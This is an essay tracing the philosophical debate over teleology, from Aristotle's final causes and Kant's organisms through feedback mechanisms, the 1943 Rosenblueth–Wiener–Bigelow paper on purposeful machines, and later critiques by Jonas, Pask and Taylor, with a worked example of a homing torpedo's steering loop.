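# Purpose and mechanism in animals and machines: the teleology debate since cybernetics

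## Final causes, efficient causes and the idea of an animal machine

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends, meaning what they are for or what goals they serve. For example, the heart beats in order to move the blood, and the cat crouches in order to catch the mouse. A mechanistic explanation instead describes the parts of the heart or the cat, how they are arranged, and how they act on one another. People use both kinds of explanation every day and seldom notice a conflict, but philosophers have long suspected one. A complete mechanistic account seems to make purposes unnecessary, yet an account of an animal that omits its purposes seems to miss the most obvious thing about it.

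The dispute took its modern form in 1943, when the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that some machines, such as target-seeking torpedoes, behave purposefully in the same sense as animals do. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but most of the ideas in dispute were already old.

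### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle held that the question "why?" has four kinds of answer. For a bronze statue of a goddess, the material cause is the bronze, and the formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue and not a lump. The efficient cause is whatever brings a change about, here the sculptor's work with hammer and mould. The final cause is the end for which something happens or exists, here honouring the goddess. "Cause" is a slightly misleading translation, since only the efficient cause is a cause in the ordinary modern sense, and the other three are closer to kinds of explanation.

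Aristotle used the craftsman to think about animals. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history and philosophy of this debate, points to a passage in the *Generation of Animals* that compares an embryo to a statue. He argues there that matter alone cannot account for a statue, which also needs the movement of the artisan's hands and the goal that guides them. Matter alone cannot account for an embryo either, and the movement that comes from the male parent plays the same role as the artisan's movement.

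Aristotle thought that the same event could have both an efficient and a final cause. Democritus explained nature by necessity alone. Aristotle agreed with him that teeth form and fall out by necessity, but added that they also do so for the sake of an end. He did not think an end had to be intended by a mind, and he thought it absurd to deny that nature has ends merely because nobody can see it deliberating. An acorn grows into an oak because of a principle of change inside it, without the acorn or anyone else planning it.

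### How final causes lost their standing

Seventeenth-century writers attacked this picture on several grounds. Francis Bacon made the practical objection that people who mixed final causes into physics stopped looking for physical ones. Someone who has learned that eyelashes exist to protect the eye may feel no need to ask how they grow. René Descartes argued that physicists can do nothing with God's purposes because they lie beyond human understanding. Neither argument shows that ends do not exist, but the new physics worked well without them. Its laws related the positions, speeds and masses of bodies, and included no goals. Aristotle's claim that a living thing has ends by nature, because it has a soul, came to look like a restatement of the puzzle.

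A more damaging objection is that explaining an event by its purpose seems to put the cause after the effect. A bird gathers twigs in March for a nest that will hold eggs in April. If the eggs explain the gathering, and explaining an event means giving its cause, then the eggs in April caused the gathering in March. Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* that the doctrine of ends turns nature upside down because it treats effects as causes. This problem is now called backward causation.

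The sculptor's case is easy to explain, because the sculptor moves the chisel according to a plan that exists before the statue does. The finished statue doesn't have to affect the past. This explanation doesn't work for acorns, and it works for the bird only if the bird has a plan. A defender of Aristotle can reply that Aristotle never said ends act as efficient causes, and that the problem arises only if we assume every cause is an efficient cause. That is fair as a reading of Aristotle, but the defender must still say how an end explains anything if it isn't an efficient cause.

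### Descartes's automata and Kant's watch

Descartes applied the new physics to the animal body. In his *Treatise on Man* he compared the nerves to the water pipes of the fountains in royal gardens, where a visitor who stepped on a hidden plate set a statue moving. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he argued that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward form of a monkey, nobody could tell it from a real monkey. A machine in human form could be detected, he thought, because it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, and because it would fail in situations its organs were not arranged to handle. He concluded that animals were automata and that human beings had a rational soul in addition to a mechanical body.

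This comparison moved purpose from the machine to its maker. A garden statue that turns its head serves the fountain-maker's purpose. Descartes described the animal body as a machine made by the hands of God, but he had already ruled God's intentions out of physics. On his account, the swallow's nest-building has a complete set of efficient causes inside the swallow, while any final cause lies outside it.

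In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that organisms differ from machines because their parts produce one another. Each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, and one wheel moves the next, but no wheel produces another wheel. Nor does a watch produce other watches, replace its lost parts or repair itself. A tree does all of these things to some degree. It produces other trees of its kind and turns outside matter into its own substance as it grows. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the branches bear the leaves and the leaves feed the tree. Kant wrote that every part of a living thing is reciprocally end and means, and that an organism has a power to form, which a machine lacks because it has only the power to move.

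Later writers have used this contrast to separate two sorts of purpose. An *extrinsic purpose* is one that a thing has because a maker or user gave it one. A knife is for cutting because people make and use it to cut, and the knife has no stake in the matter. An *intrinsic purpose* belongs to a thing itself, whatever anyone else wants from it, and the tree's growth and self-repair are the standard example. (Kant's own "outer" purposiveness was a little different. He meant the usefulness of one natural thing to another, as of grass to cattle.)

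Kant held that human beings cannot make sense of an organism unless they judge it as though purpose governed it. He treated this as a rule for investigating organisms, which neither explains them nor proves anything about how they came to be. He did not claim to have found intrinsic purposes acting in nature as physical forces. He also doubted that a Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered.

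### A machine that corrects itself

Kant's example was a watch, which doesn't correct its own errors. If it gains five minutes a day, it goes on gaining them. In 1788 James Watt fitted the steam engine with a device that corrects the engine's speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

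This is *negative feedback*, a form of control in which the gap between an actual state and a goal state drives a correction that reduces the gap. It is called negative because the correction opposes the error. Engineers call a machine that controls its own output in this way a *servomechanism*. Watt's governor does not fully restore the engine's speed under a heavier load. The engine then needs more steam, so the valve must stay wider open, which requires the balls to sit lower, and they sit lower only when the engine runs slightly slower.

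The governor matters to the debate over final causes because it tends to return an engine to a certain speed after a disturbance, entirely through efficient causes. The engine's present speed sets the height of the balls, which sets the valve. It is correct to say that the valve closes "in order to" slow the engine, and this does not imply that the engine's future speed influences the valve. A governor does not grow, heal or build other governors, so it leaves Kant's contrast between machines and organisms intact. But it is a counterexample to the assumption that a machine can only run through a fixed sequence, whatever happens around it.

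### Purpose as a feature of behaviour

Well before cybernetics, American philosophers and psychologists whom Nahas calls "purposive behaviourists" compared such devices to animals. Behaviourists, most famously John B. Watson, wanted psychology to study observable behaviour and give up introspection. Watson's critics within the movement accepted this method but denied that it required them to give up purpose, because they argued that purpose can be observed in what an animal does.

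Edwin Holt, in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), built the case from an imaginary water animal. It has an eye-spot on each side of its front end, and a nerve joins each eye-spot to the rear fin on the opposite side. Light on the right eye drives the left fin, which turns the animal to the right like a rowing boat with one oar. With only this reflex it would spin. With both, it turns until the light reaches the two eyes equally, and then the fins together drive it straight towards the light. If the light moves, the animal changes course. Holt then added a heat-sensitive spot that stops the fins when the water grows too hot, which keeps the animal from swimming into water that would kill it. He claimed that the animal already had two purposes, and that these consisted only of three reflexes and the way they were joined.

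Holt contrasted the swimming animal with a rocket, whose flight can be understood by looking at the powder and chamber inside it. To understand the animal's swimming, one must look outside it, at the lamp. He generalised the point in a companion article, *Response and Cognition I*. Psychologists, he wrote, still held a "bead theory" of causation, in which each state of the body causes the next, like beads on a string. Physicists had replaced it with laws that state how one thing varies with another, such as how a stone's fall depends on the mass of the earth and the distance to its centre. Psychologists should likewise ask what the organism is doing, and keep observing until they find the object with which its movements vary. For example, a man seen passing the window may be walking to the theatre or, if he is a journalist, towards the article he will write about the evening.

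Holt required behaviour to vary with something outside the body and to release energy already stored in the body. The second requirement excludes a falling stone, whose motion depends on something outside it. The first excludes gunpowder, which releases stored energy but does not vary with anything external. He believed that nothing met both requirements before organisms with integrated reflexes appeared. He seems not to have considered a thermostat-controlled furnace, which burns stored fuel according to the temperature of a room. Nahas observes that such a device satisfies Holt's definition as it stands.

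In *A study of purpose*, the Princeton psychologist Howard Warren (1916) looked for common ground between mechanists and vitalists. Vitalists held that life depends on a special non-physical principle. According to Nahas, Warren compared purposive anticipation with a governor that regulates the speed of a wheel, but denied that the comparison implied a guiding spirit in the governor. Warren also insisted that a self-regulating device has a purpose only insofar as somebody has given it one.

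A year later the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave the period's most careful treatment of purpose in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). He first argued that many things tend towards an end state without having it as a purpose. A ball rolling on grass comes to rest, but it doesn't roll for the sake of resting. He also rejected the argument that purpose is respectable because the laws of motion can be read backwards as well as forwards in time. One can infer a falling body's earlier speed from its later speed, but only because the later speed already depends on how long the body has been falling.

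Perry was impressed by a different pattern, which he called complementary adjustment and wrote as E + R = C. E is the action of the environment, R is the response, and C is an outcome that stays constant, or moves through a fixed series, while E varies. Coughing fits the pattern, as do growth towards a mature size and a bird's migration, which as a whole offsets a winter that has not yet arrived. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust, but it does not fit because it does nothing to counteract the wind. An ordinary clock merely runs down, but one that rewound its own spring whenever the tension fell would resemble an organism in this respect. The steam-engine governor and the thermostat apparently do fit. Perry called their human design "accidental so far as these automatisms themselves are concerned", since such a mechanism might have arisen in nature.

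Perry and Warren disagreed on that point, and the disagreement has never fully ended. Perry was right that a mechanism's origin is separate from its operation. Two thermostats with the same parts work in the same way, whoever or whatever assembled them. But they may have different purposes, because a purpose may depend on more than how a thing works.

Perry proposed to reserve the word "purpose" for behaviour that an animal can modify. A thermostat's response, he argued, occurs because of the stimulus. The response also leads to a constant result, but that result does not determine whether it occurs. In his papers of the following years, as Nahas describes them, Perry found the missing element in learning by trial and error. An animal tries one movement after another and keeps the one that succeeds, so the movement persists because of what it achieved. This account also avoids backward causation,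 because the achievements are past ones. To explain why the animal tries different movements, Perry had to assume a standing propensity inside it that determines what counts as success, but he never made it very clear what a propensity was.

Edward Tolman, who had studied under Holt and Perry, made a similar criterion central to his psychology. According to a reviewer's summary of *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he defined purpose by persistence and docility, meaning teachableness, and held that even a single-celled Paramecium could show both. The idea became influential through his experiments with rats. Tolman at first identified purpose with the behaviour itself. After his student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it from the behaviour, he conceded the point but maintained that the inference was objective. In *Purpose and Cognition*, a history of Tolman's work, Carroll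 finds a lasting tension between Tolman's references to cognition and the behaviourism around him.

Clark Hull was less willing to accept talk of inner purposes. He tried to derive purposive behaviour from habits, and he advised psychologists to picture the organism occasionally as a self-maintaining robot. If the theorist could imagine building the robot, he reasoned, the theory could not contain a hidden vital force.

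Wiener took courses with Holt and Perry as a graduate student at Harvard. Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced cybernetics limited and circumstantial, but their account of purpose closely resembles the cybernetic one. He thinks both accounts have trouble distinguishing an animal's purpose from one that a designer has given a machine, because they define purpose by outward behaviour.

We can explain why a furnace lit at six in the morning by describing the switch, the wiring and the burner, without referring to anything that happened later. We can still ask why the thermostat is set to twenty degrees, and the answer is that somebody dislikes the cold. But nobody chose a migrating bird's destination for it. If a machine's efficient causes produce its goal-seeking, what is left for a final cause to explain?

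## The target-seeking torpedo: purpose defined as negative feedback

Norbert Wiener came to this question through anti-aircraft guns. By 1940 planes flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's speed, as Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948), so a gunner who aimed at a plane's current position would miss. Hitting the plane required forecasting its path and aiming at the point where the shell would meet it.

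The simplest forecast continues the plane's present course in a straight line. Once the first shell has burst, though, the pilot is likely to zigzag. If he could manoeuvre with complete freedom, prediction would be nearly hopeless. But a very sharp turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane. His controls also act slowly, because they change the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only then its position. And a frightened man tends to do what he was trained to do. The plane's recent track therefore helps predict where it will go next, and Wiener worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on apparatus to make that prediction.

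The apparatus never became a weapon. The better it predicted smooth curves, the more easily small irregularities made it oscillate, and Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special equipment for curved paths. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says that the project was not a success. But Wiener and Bigelow had to describe human beings in the same mathematics as machines, because one person flew the target and another usually pointed the gun. They concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary action.

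Wiener's example was picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes, and even an anatomist could not do it by willing each contraction in turn. A person wills only to pick up the pencil, and the amount by which it is not yet picked up then shrinks at each stage of the movement. Wiener argued that this requires the nervous system to keep receiving information about the remaining gap from the eyes or from the sense organs in the muscles and joints.

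Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) traces how Wiener came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of human feedback systems in general. This was a large step, because a pilot under fire is predictable only after physics, fear and drill have taken away most of his choices, and someone deciding how to spend a free afternoon is less constrained.

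### The classification of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to classify an object's behaviour without looking inside it. They would study only its output, which is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition includes a rolling stone, and they admitted that the term would be too broad to be useful unless they subdivided it.

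They first divided behaviour into active and passive by its source of energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its output. Holt had set a similar requirement for purposive behaviour in 1915. A thrown stone is passive because its energy came from the thrower's arm. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that remains in the air around it.

They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, calling it purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition that brings the object into a "definite correlation", whether temporal or spatial, with some other thing or event. A torpedo striking a ship is such a condition.

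They conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, but defended it by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions. They called this a physiological fact and used it to explain why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. In their view, such stimulation triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose. This is odd support for a behaviouristic definition, since it depends on what people are aware of when they act. It also applies directly only to people, so extending it to machines has to rest on a likeness in behaviour.

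Rosenblueth and his colleagues denied that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that its behaviour has no purpose. A clock moves in an orderly way and its designer had a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any specific final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it performs. By contrast, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

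"Intrinsic" here means that the pursuit of the goal is built into the machine's performance, and the torpedo plainly meets that condition. Its purpose is much less clearly intrinsic in the sense derived from Kant, since it seeks ships only because a navy wanted ships sunk.

Rosenblueth and colleagues next divided purposeful behaviour by whether it used feedback. They meant negative feedback, as in Watt's governor, rather than positive feedback, as when an amplifier returns part of its output as an input of the same sign and so adds to the original signal. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that used negative feedback. Their example of purposeful behaviour without feedback was a snake striking at a frog. The strike probably ends before nerve impulses can travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so the snake misses if the frog jumps.

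This is awkward because they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The snake can still fit that claim, since it sees the frog before it strikes and so has received a signal from the goal at some time. But their second example is a machine that is insensitive to light and that someone sets to run into a luminous object. Only the person who aimed the machine received a signal from the object. It is hard to see how this machine differs from a well-aimed gun, which they had excluded from the class of purposeful machines a page earlier.

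Finally, they divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to but shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will be. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. They called this first-order prediction because the cat predicts only one path, the mouse's. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower must also predict the path of the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. By this count, Wiener and Bigelow's gunnery problem required second-order prediction.

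Prediction also depends on the senses. They argued that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent carries information about distance but not time. They guessed, without offering experimental evidence, that the nervous system of a rat or a dog does not permit third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit might explain part of the gap between humans and other mammals.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues acknowledged that behaviour could equally be sorted in other ways, such as into continuous and discontinuous. They wrote that each division arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and lumps together whatever lacks it. Their scheme had the merit of applying to both machines and organisms. They insisted, though, that the two differ deeply in structure. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, while machines consist mostly of metal. Nerve fibres conduct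 about a thousand impulses a second, compared with a million or more in electronic equipment. They remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat. Only for the broad classes of behaviour is Pickering right that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans.

### A steering loop and a shaking hand

A simplified torpedo shows how negative feedback works and how it fails. Suppose the torpedo is heading 40 degrees to the right of a ship. A listening device in its nose measures this error, *e*, the rudder turns the torpedo back by a fixed multiple, *k*, of the error, and the device measures again. The new error is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. A negative error means the torpedo points to the left of the ship.

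| Correction, as a multiple of the error | Start | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| 2.5 | 40 | −60 | 90 | −135 |

If each correction is half the error, the torpedo halves its error each time and settles on the target. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the torpedo overshoots, but by less each time. At twice the error, it swings from side to side forever. Above that, for example at two and a half times, each correction is in the right direction but leaves the torpedo pointing further from the ship than before.

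A delayed correction can do the same damage as one that is too strong. Suppose the torpedo corrects exactly the whole error, which in the table brings it on target at once, but always acts on the previous measurement. Its errors then run 40, 40, 0, −40, −40, 0, 40 and so on. When the torpedo first points straight at the ship, a correction for the earlier error pushes it 40 degrees off course. The correction arrives so late that it adds to the error, which is roughly what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies.

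Engineers called this fault hunting and knew it well from the steam-powered steering gear of ships, where too abrupt a correction made the rudder overshoot, then overshoot further the other way, until the mechanism broke down. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if voluntary movement depends on feedback, people should suffer from hunting too. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any disease makes patients overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably when they try to pick up something like a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

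The 1943 paper describes such a patient, who shows no obvious disorder at rest. When the patient is asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The last row of the table shows the same pattern, in which each attempt to correct the hand's position produces a larger error on the other side. The comparison also explains why the patient is steady at rest, when there is no movement to correct. Wiener contrasted the condition with tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that destroys the sense of where one's limbs are. Patients with tabes dorsalis lack this feedback, and those who cannot make up for it by watching cannot pick up the pencil at all.

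The authors suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. By Wiener's account, he and Bigelow predicted what the disorder would look like before they knew it existed, which makes the match better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. But the match was still only a resemblance between two kinds of swinging, and it did not show which nerves form the loop or what the cerebellum does in it.

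Wiener and Rosenblueth attempted a more exact study in Mexico in 1946. They used cats with the upper brain disconnected and the spinal cord cut, fixed a thigh muscle to a lever, and loaded the muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically. They calculated a rhythm of about 13.9 contractions a second, using measurements of how single impulses passed through the nerves and muscle and the methods engineers used to analyze hunting in machines. The observed rhythms ranged from 7 to 30 contractions a second but mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, though he thought the work too hurried to publish without confirmation.

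This is decent evidence that nerves and muscles form control loops which engineers can analyse, but much weaker evidence that purpose consists in such loops. The reflex in that thigh muscle resists stretching, so it would seem to be teleological by the 1943 definition, but few people would say that a cat in this condition, or its leg, was trying to do anything.

### Purpose without final causes

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not claim to reduce final causes to efficient ones by showing that the pursuit of an end is just a loop of ordinary pushes and pulls, though people often credit it with doing so. It describes purposefulness, as defined there, as "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and states that causality and final causes are beyond its scope.

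Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that teleology had fallen into discredit chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. In their view, scientists had rightly rejected that idea but had also stopped studying purpose. They wanted to revive the study of purpose without the backward cause, so they used "teleological behaviour" to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleological behaviour in this sense can be deterministic. The clock and the torpedo may be equally deterministic, though only the torpedo's behaviour is teleological.

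Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow left open what a final cause might still explain, but their example helps anyone who wants to argue that it explains nothing. The torpedo steers by the sound of a ship that is already in the water, and the future collision plays no part in producing that sound. Every step from the sound to the rudder is a matter of efficient causes. But the reductionist needs the further premise that purpose is nothing more than behaviour of this kind. A definition cannot establish that, since the three were free to restrict the word as they liked.

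Nahas describes the article as famous for proposing that feedback mechanisms can explain teleological behaviour. He also describes it as a model case of the "artifact model" of teleology, which treats the likeness between organisms and machines as enough to characterise purpose. This is a fair description of the article's influence, but the article itself uses feedback to define teleological behaviour. The authors had also assigned the study of inner mechanisms to "functional" analysis, which they distinguished from their own.

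Their loose use of "goal" later caused trouble. They defined a goal as a final condition, such as the torpedo's hitting the ship, but they also wrote of "signals from the goal", and only the ship can emit signals. The two meanings are easy to confuse as long as the ship is there, but the philosopher Richard Taylor soon objected that people also look for things that are not there.

### The Teleological Society and the Macy conferences

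Rosenblueth presented the ideas before the paper appeared, at a 1942 meeting in New York on the nervous system, sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. Warren McCulloch, who studied the organisation of the brain's cortex, was in the audience.

Wiener proposed "teleology" as the name of the whole field. On 28 December 1944, shortly before a private meeting of engineers, mathematicians and physiologists, he suggested that the group form a permanent Teleological Society, with a journal called *Teleology* or *Teleologia*. The group met at Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945 (Wiener's own book dates the meeting a year too early) and postponed founding the society until after the war, because much of their work was secret. The letters quoted in *The Preliminary Phase of the Princeton Meeting* therefore contradict a chronology published by ABC-CLIO, which says that Wiener, McCulloch and others formed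 the society in 1944. The plan then failed, which Bigelow attributed partly to a clash of personalities.

Despite the proposed name, purpose was not a main topic. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke about computing machines, Wiener about communication engineering, and McCulloch and the neuroanatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó about the organisation of the brain. They set up four working groups, one on filtering and prediction, two on uses of fast computation, and one on neurology.

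Wiener and Rosenblueth took up the subject again in New York in March 1946, at the first of ten conferences sponsored by the Macy Foundation. The meeting was about feedback mechanisms and "circular causal systems" in biology and society. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Wiener surveyed automatic self-regulating mechanisms, and Rosenblueth then described purposive behaviour much as he had in 1942. The participants included social scientists such as the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, and their involvement helped spread the idea of feedback well beyond gunnery and muscle control.

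The emphasis was also moving from energy to signals. The 1943 classification had begun with the source of an object's energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a later summary from within the movement, calls energy immaterial because information is what travels round the circuit. In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues settled on the name "cybernetics" for the field, from the Greek word for a steersman.

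### Jonas and the human pilot

A steersman is a person and, unlike a steering mechanism, can have reasons for wanting to reach the harbour. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) that Wiener and his colleagues had overlooked this difference. He began with their definition of a goal, which he thought confused an end as a final state with an end as an aim.

A machine can reach a final condition that is not its purpose. A clock stops when its spring runs down, but its purpose is to show the time while it runs. A definite correlation with another object is also not enough to establish a purpose. A planet's position bears a precise relation to the sun at every moment, but nobody supposes that the planet aims to maintain that relation.

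Rosenblueth and colleagues can reply that their definition of teleological behaviour requires error correction, and neither the clock nor the planet corrects an error. This is a good reply, but it makes the definition depend entirely on feedback. An error is also always relative to something, so we can say that the torpedo is 40 degrees off course only if we have already taken the ship as its goal.

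Jonas also considered the torpedo's parts. The receiver vibrates when sound reaches it, a relay passes a current, and a motor turns the rudder. Each part acts on the next blindly, as one clock wheel turns another, and none of them has any concern with ships. He thought that arranging such parts in a loop makes the mechanism more complicated but does not give it a purpose.

As it stands, this argument from the blindness of the parts would also show that people have no purposes, and Jonas certainly believed that they do. A neuron, to a first approximation, fires when enough signals reach it within a short time. No neuron is thirsty or knows what a glass of water is. A whole does sometimes lack a property because all its parts lack it. If no part of a machine contains iron, then the machine contains no iron. But a torpedo can follow a ship even though no single part of it can. Jonas would need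 to show that having a purpose is more like containing iron than like following a ship.

A more careful version replaces the claim that blind parts exclude purpose with the weaker claim that we have no reason to suppose the torpedo wants anything, because an engineer can account for everything it does without supposing so. We do have a reason in our own case, because each of us knows from the inside what it is to want a drink. This version avoids the problem with neurons but raises another. A complete physiology of the frog might leave an outside observer with no reason to ascribe purposes to the frog, and we cannot find out from the inside whether it has any. Jonas needed something that organisms share and machines lack, and he looked for it in an organism's need to keep itself alive.

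His example of a human pilot avoids this difficulty. Suppose the navy replaces the steering mechanism with a man who watches the ship and turns the rudder. The torpedo follows the same course as before, and an observer who records only its movements must classify it in the same way. But the man has a purpose. He may want to sink the ship, obey an order, or be remembered as brave. If the navy puts the mechanism back, the torpedo still follows the same course, but no one aboard has a purpose. Jonas concluded that cyberneticists had mistaken *serving* a purpose for *having* one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, as a hammer serves a carpenter's, but has none of its own.

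A cyberneticist can answer that the pilot and the mechanism seem to behave alike only because we have watched them so briefly. If the pilot learned by radio that the ship was friendly, he would turn away. If the war ended, he might go home. These actions are also behaviour, and a more elaborate machine might do the equivalent. So the example shows that one stretch of steering is too little evidence to identify a purpose, because the same course is consistent with many purposes in the pilot and perhaps with none in a machine. It does not prove that purpose is something beyond behaviour.

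Jonas, however, seems to be right about the torpedo itself. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had shown that seeking a target can be intrinsic to a machine's performance, but it does not follow that sinking ships is the machine's own purpose. Nahas draws a stronger conclusion from the mid-century continental critics of cybernetics. He holds that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, so the purposes of artefacts depend on agents' purposes and cannot be used to explain them.

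### Goals for a system and goals in it

In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask distinguished a purpose *for* a system from a purpose *in* it, a distinction missing from Jonas's contrast between serving a purpose and having one. The purpose for a torpedo is what its makers and users want it to do, which is to sink enemy ships. The purpose in the torpedo is the condition its own corrections tend towards. For a torpedo that homes on sound, this might be having the loudest propeller noise straight ahead.

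The two goals coincide as long as the loudest noise comes from an enemy ship. Torpedoes that homed on sound came into use in 1943, and Allied ships were soon towing noisemakers as decoys. A torpedo that turns towards a noisemaker is still working, since its error shrinks with each correction, as in the first row of the table, but it meets only the goal in it and not the goal for it. Conversely, a badly damped torpedo might swing wildly and hit the right ship by luck.

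The goal in the torpedo is therefore more than a reflection of what its users want. An engineer who captured one without knowing what it was for could discover this goal by moving sources of noise around it and watching how the rudder responded. The 1943 paper was right about this, and the comparison with a hammer obscures it. A hammer has a goal for it, but it does not correct its own movement. Still, having a goal in it, in Pask's sense, gives the torpedo much less than the pilot has. The designers chose the goal and could replace it by rewiring the receiver, and it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it succeeds.

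Pask also separated systems by how an observer finds out their goals. Some can state their goals in a language the observer shares, and can adopt new ones on request. Others are "taciturn", and the observer has to discover or assert what they are pursuing. The pilot is in the first group, and the torpedo and the frog are in the second. Pask warned that an observer who has settled on a goal in a taciturn system tends to treat it as the goal for the system too, but a decoy shows that the two can differ. The engineer with the captured torpedo can avoid this mistake by experiment, but only because there are noises to move around. If the torpedo were searching an empty sea, its corrections would not indicate any target.

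## Searching for something that is not there: the problem of the missing goal

A homing torpedo has nothing to steer by when there is no target. A man who has lost his keys is in a similar position, but he still searches his coat, then the kitchen drawer, then the car. He is looking for his keys throughout, even if they fell down a drain yesterday.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that an object can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct its behaviour at some time. A man looking for his lost keys meets this condition because he saw them yesterday. But an alchemist who spends his life looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance that would turn lead into gold, does not meet it, because no alchemist ever received a signal from one. The *missing-goal problem* is that people and animals can direct their behaviour at something that does not exist or that they never reach.

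The philosopher Richard Taylor raised the problem in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. The issue carried his criticism of the 1943 paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener without Bigelow, and Taylor's rejoinder.

### Taylor's comments

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, complained that the 1943 definitions excluded very little. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a static object such as a milestone "behaves" whenever a car passes it. The definition of a goal is hardly narrower. It requires a definite correlation with another object or event, but the 1943 paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it. Taylor therefore took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

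Everything that comes to rest stands in some relation to something. Suppose a lorry with its engine running and nobody in the cab rolls across a car park and hits a wall. Its behaviour is active because it supplied its own energy, and it has reached a definite position relative to the wall.

The cyberneticists could answer that hitting walls is not intrinsic to how a lorry works. But they had called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which leaves the choice of goal to the interpreter. An observer could pick the collision, the lorry's ending up forty metres from a church, or its stopping at noon. Taylor suspected that nobody can settle on a goal for a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We pick the ship as the torpedo's goal partly because we know what navies want. He was right about the lorry and anything else that doesn't correct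 its course, but only partly right about the torpedo, because experiments with decoys would reveal what it steers towards.

The account therefore has to depend mostly on negative feedback. Taylor restated this as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. One of his examples was a compass needle. If someone pushes the needle off north, the earth's field pulls it back, and if it overshoots, the field pulls it the other way. On this reading, the needle behaves teleologically.

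The philosopher and cyberneticist Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought Taylor had misunderstood feedback. The same effect can lead to different actions, because the machine responds to the difference between a signal and an internal reference value. For example, a room temperature of 18 degrees starts the furnace if the thermostat is set to 20, but not if it is set to 15. A compass needle has no internal reference value, so the magnetic field alone determines where it comes to rest. Von Glasersfeld was right about the compass but a little hard on Taylor, who had called the effects causal *factors* without claiming they were the only ones.

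### The reply and the rejoinder

Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor had objected to almost everything in their paper. They made a concession about the compass. In the passage that von Glasersfeld quotes, they classed the needle's behaviour as passive but thought it desirable to regard its motion as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. This changed their 1943 scheme, which had divided only *active* behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Taylor had complained that the scheme made purpose too common, and the change made it more common still.

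They argued mainly that if we call an animal's behaviour purposeful because of traits anyone can observe, we should use the same word for a machine that shows the same traits. *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (Rózsahegyi, 1969), a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, collects some of their examples. An acoustic torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, a light-seeking machine's is the light, and a mechanical dog's is the rabbit it chases. In their view, the designer's intentions had no bearing on these goals.

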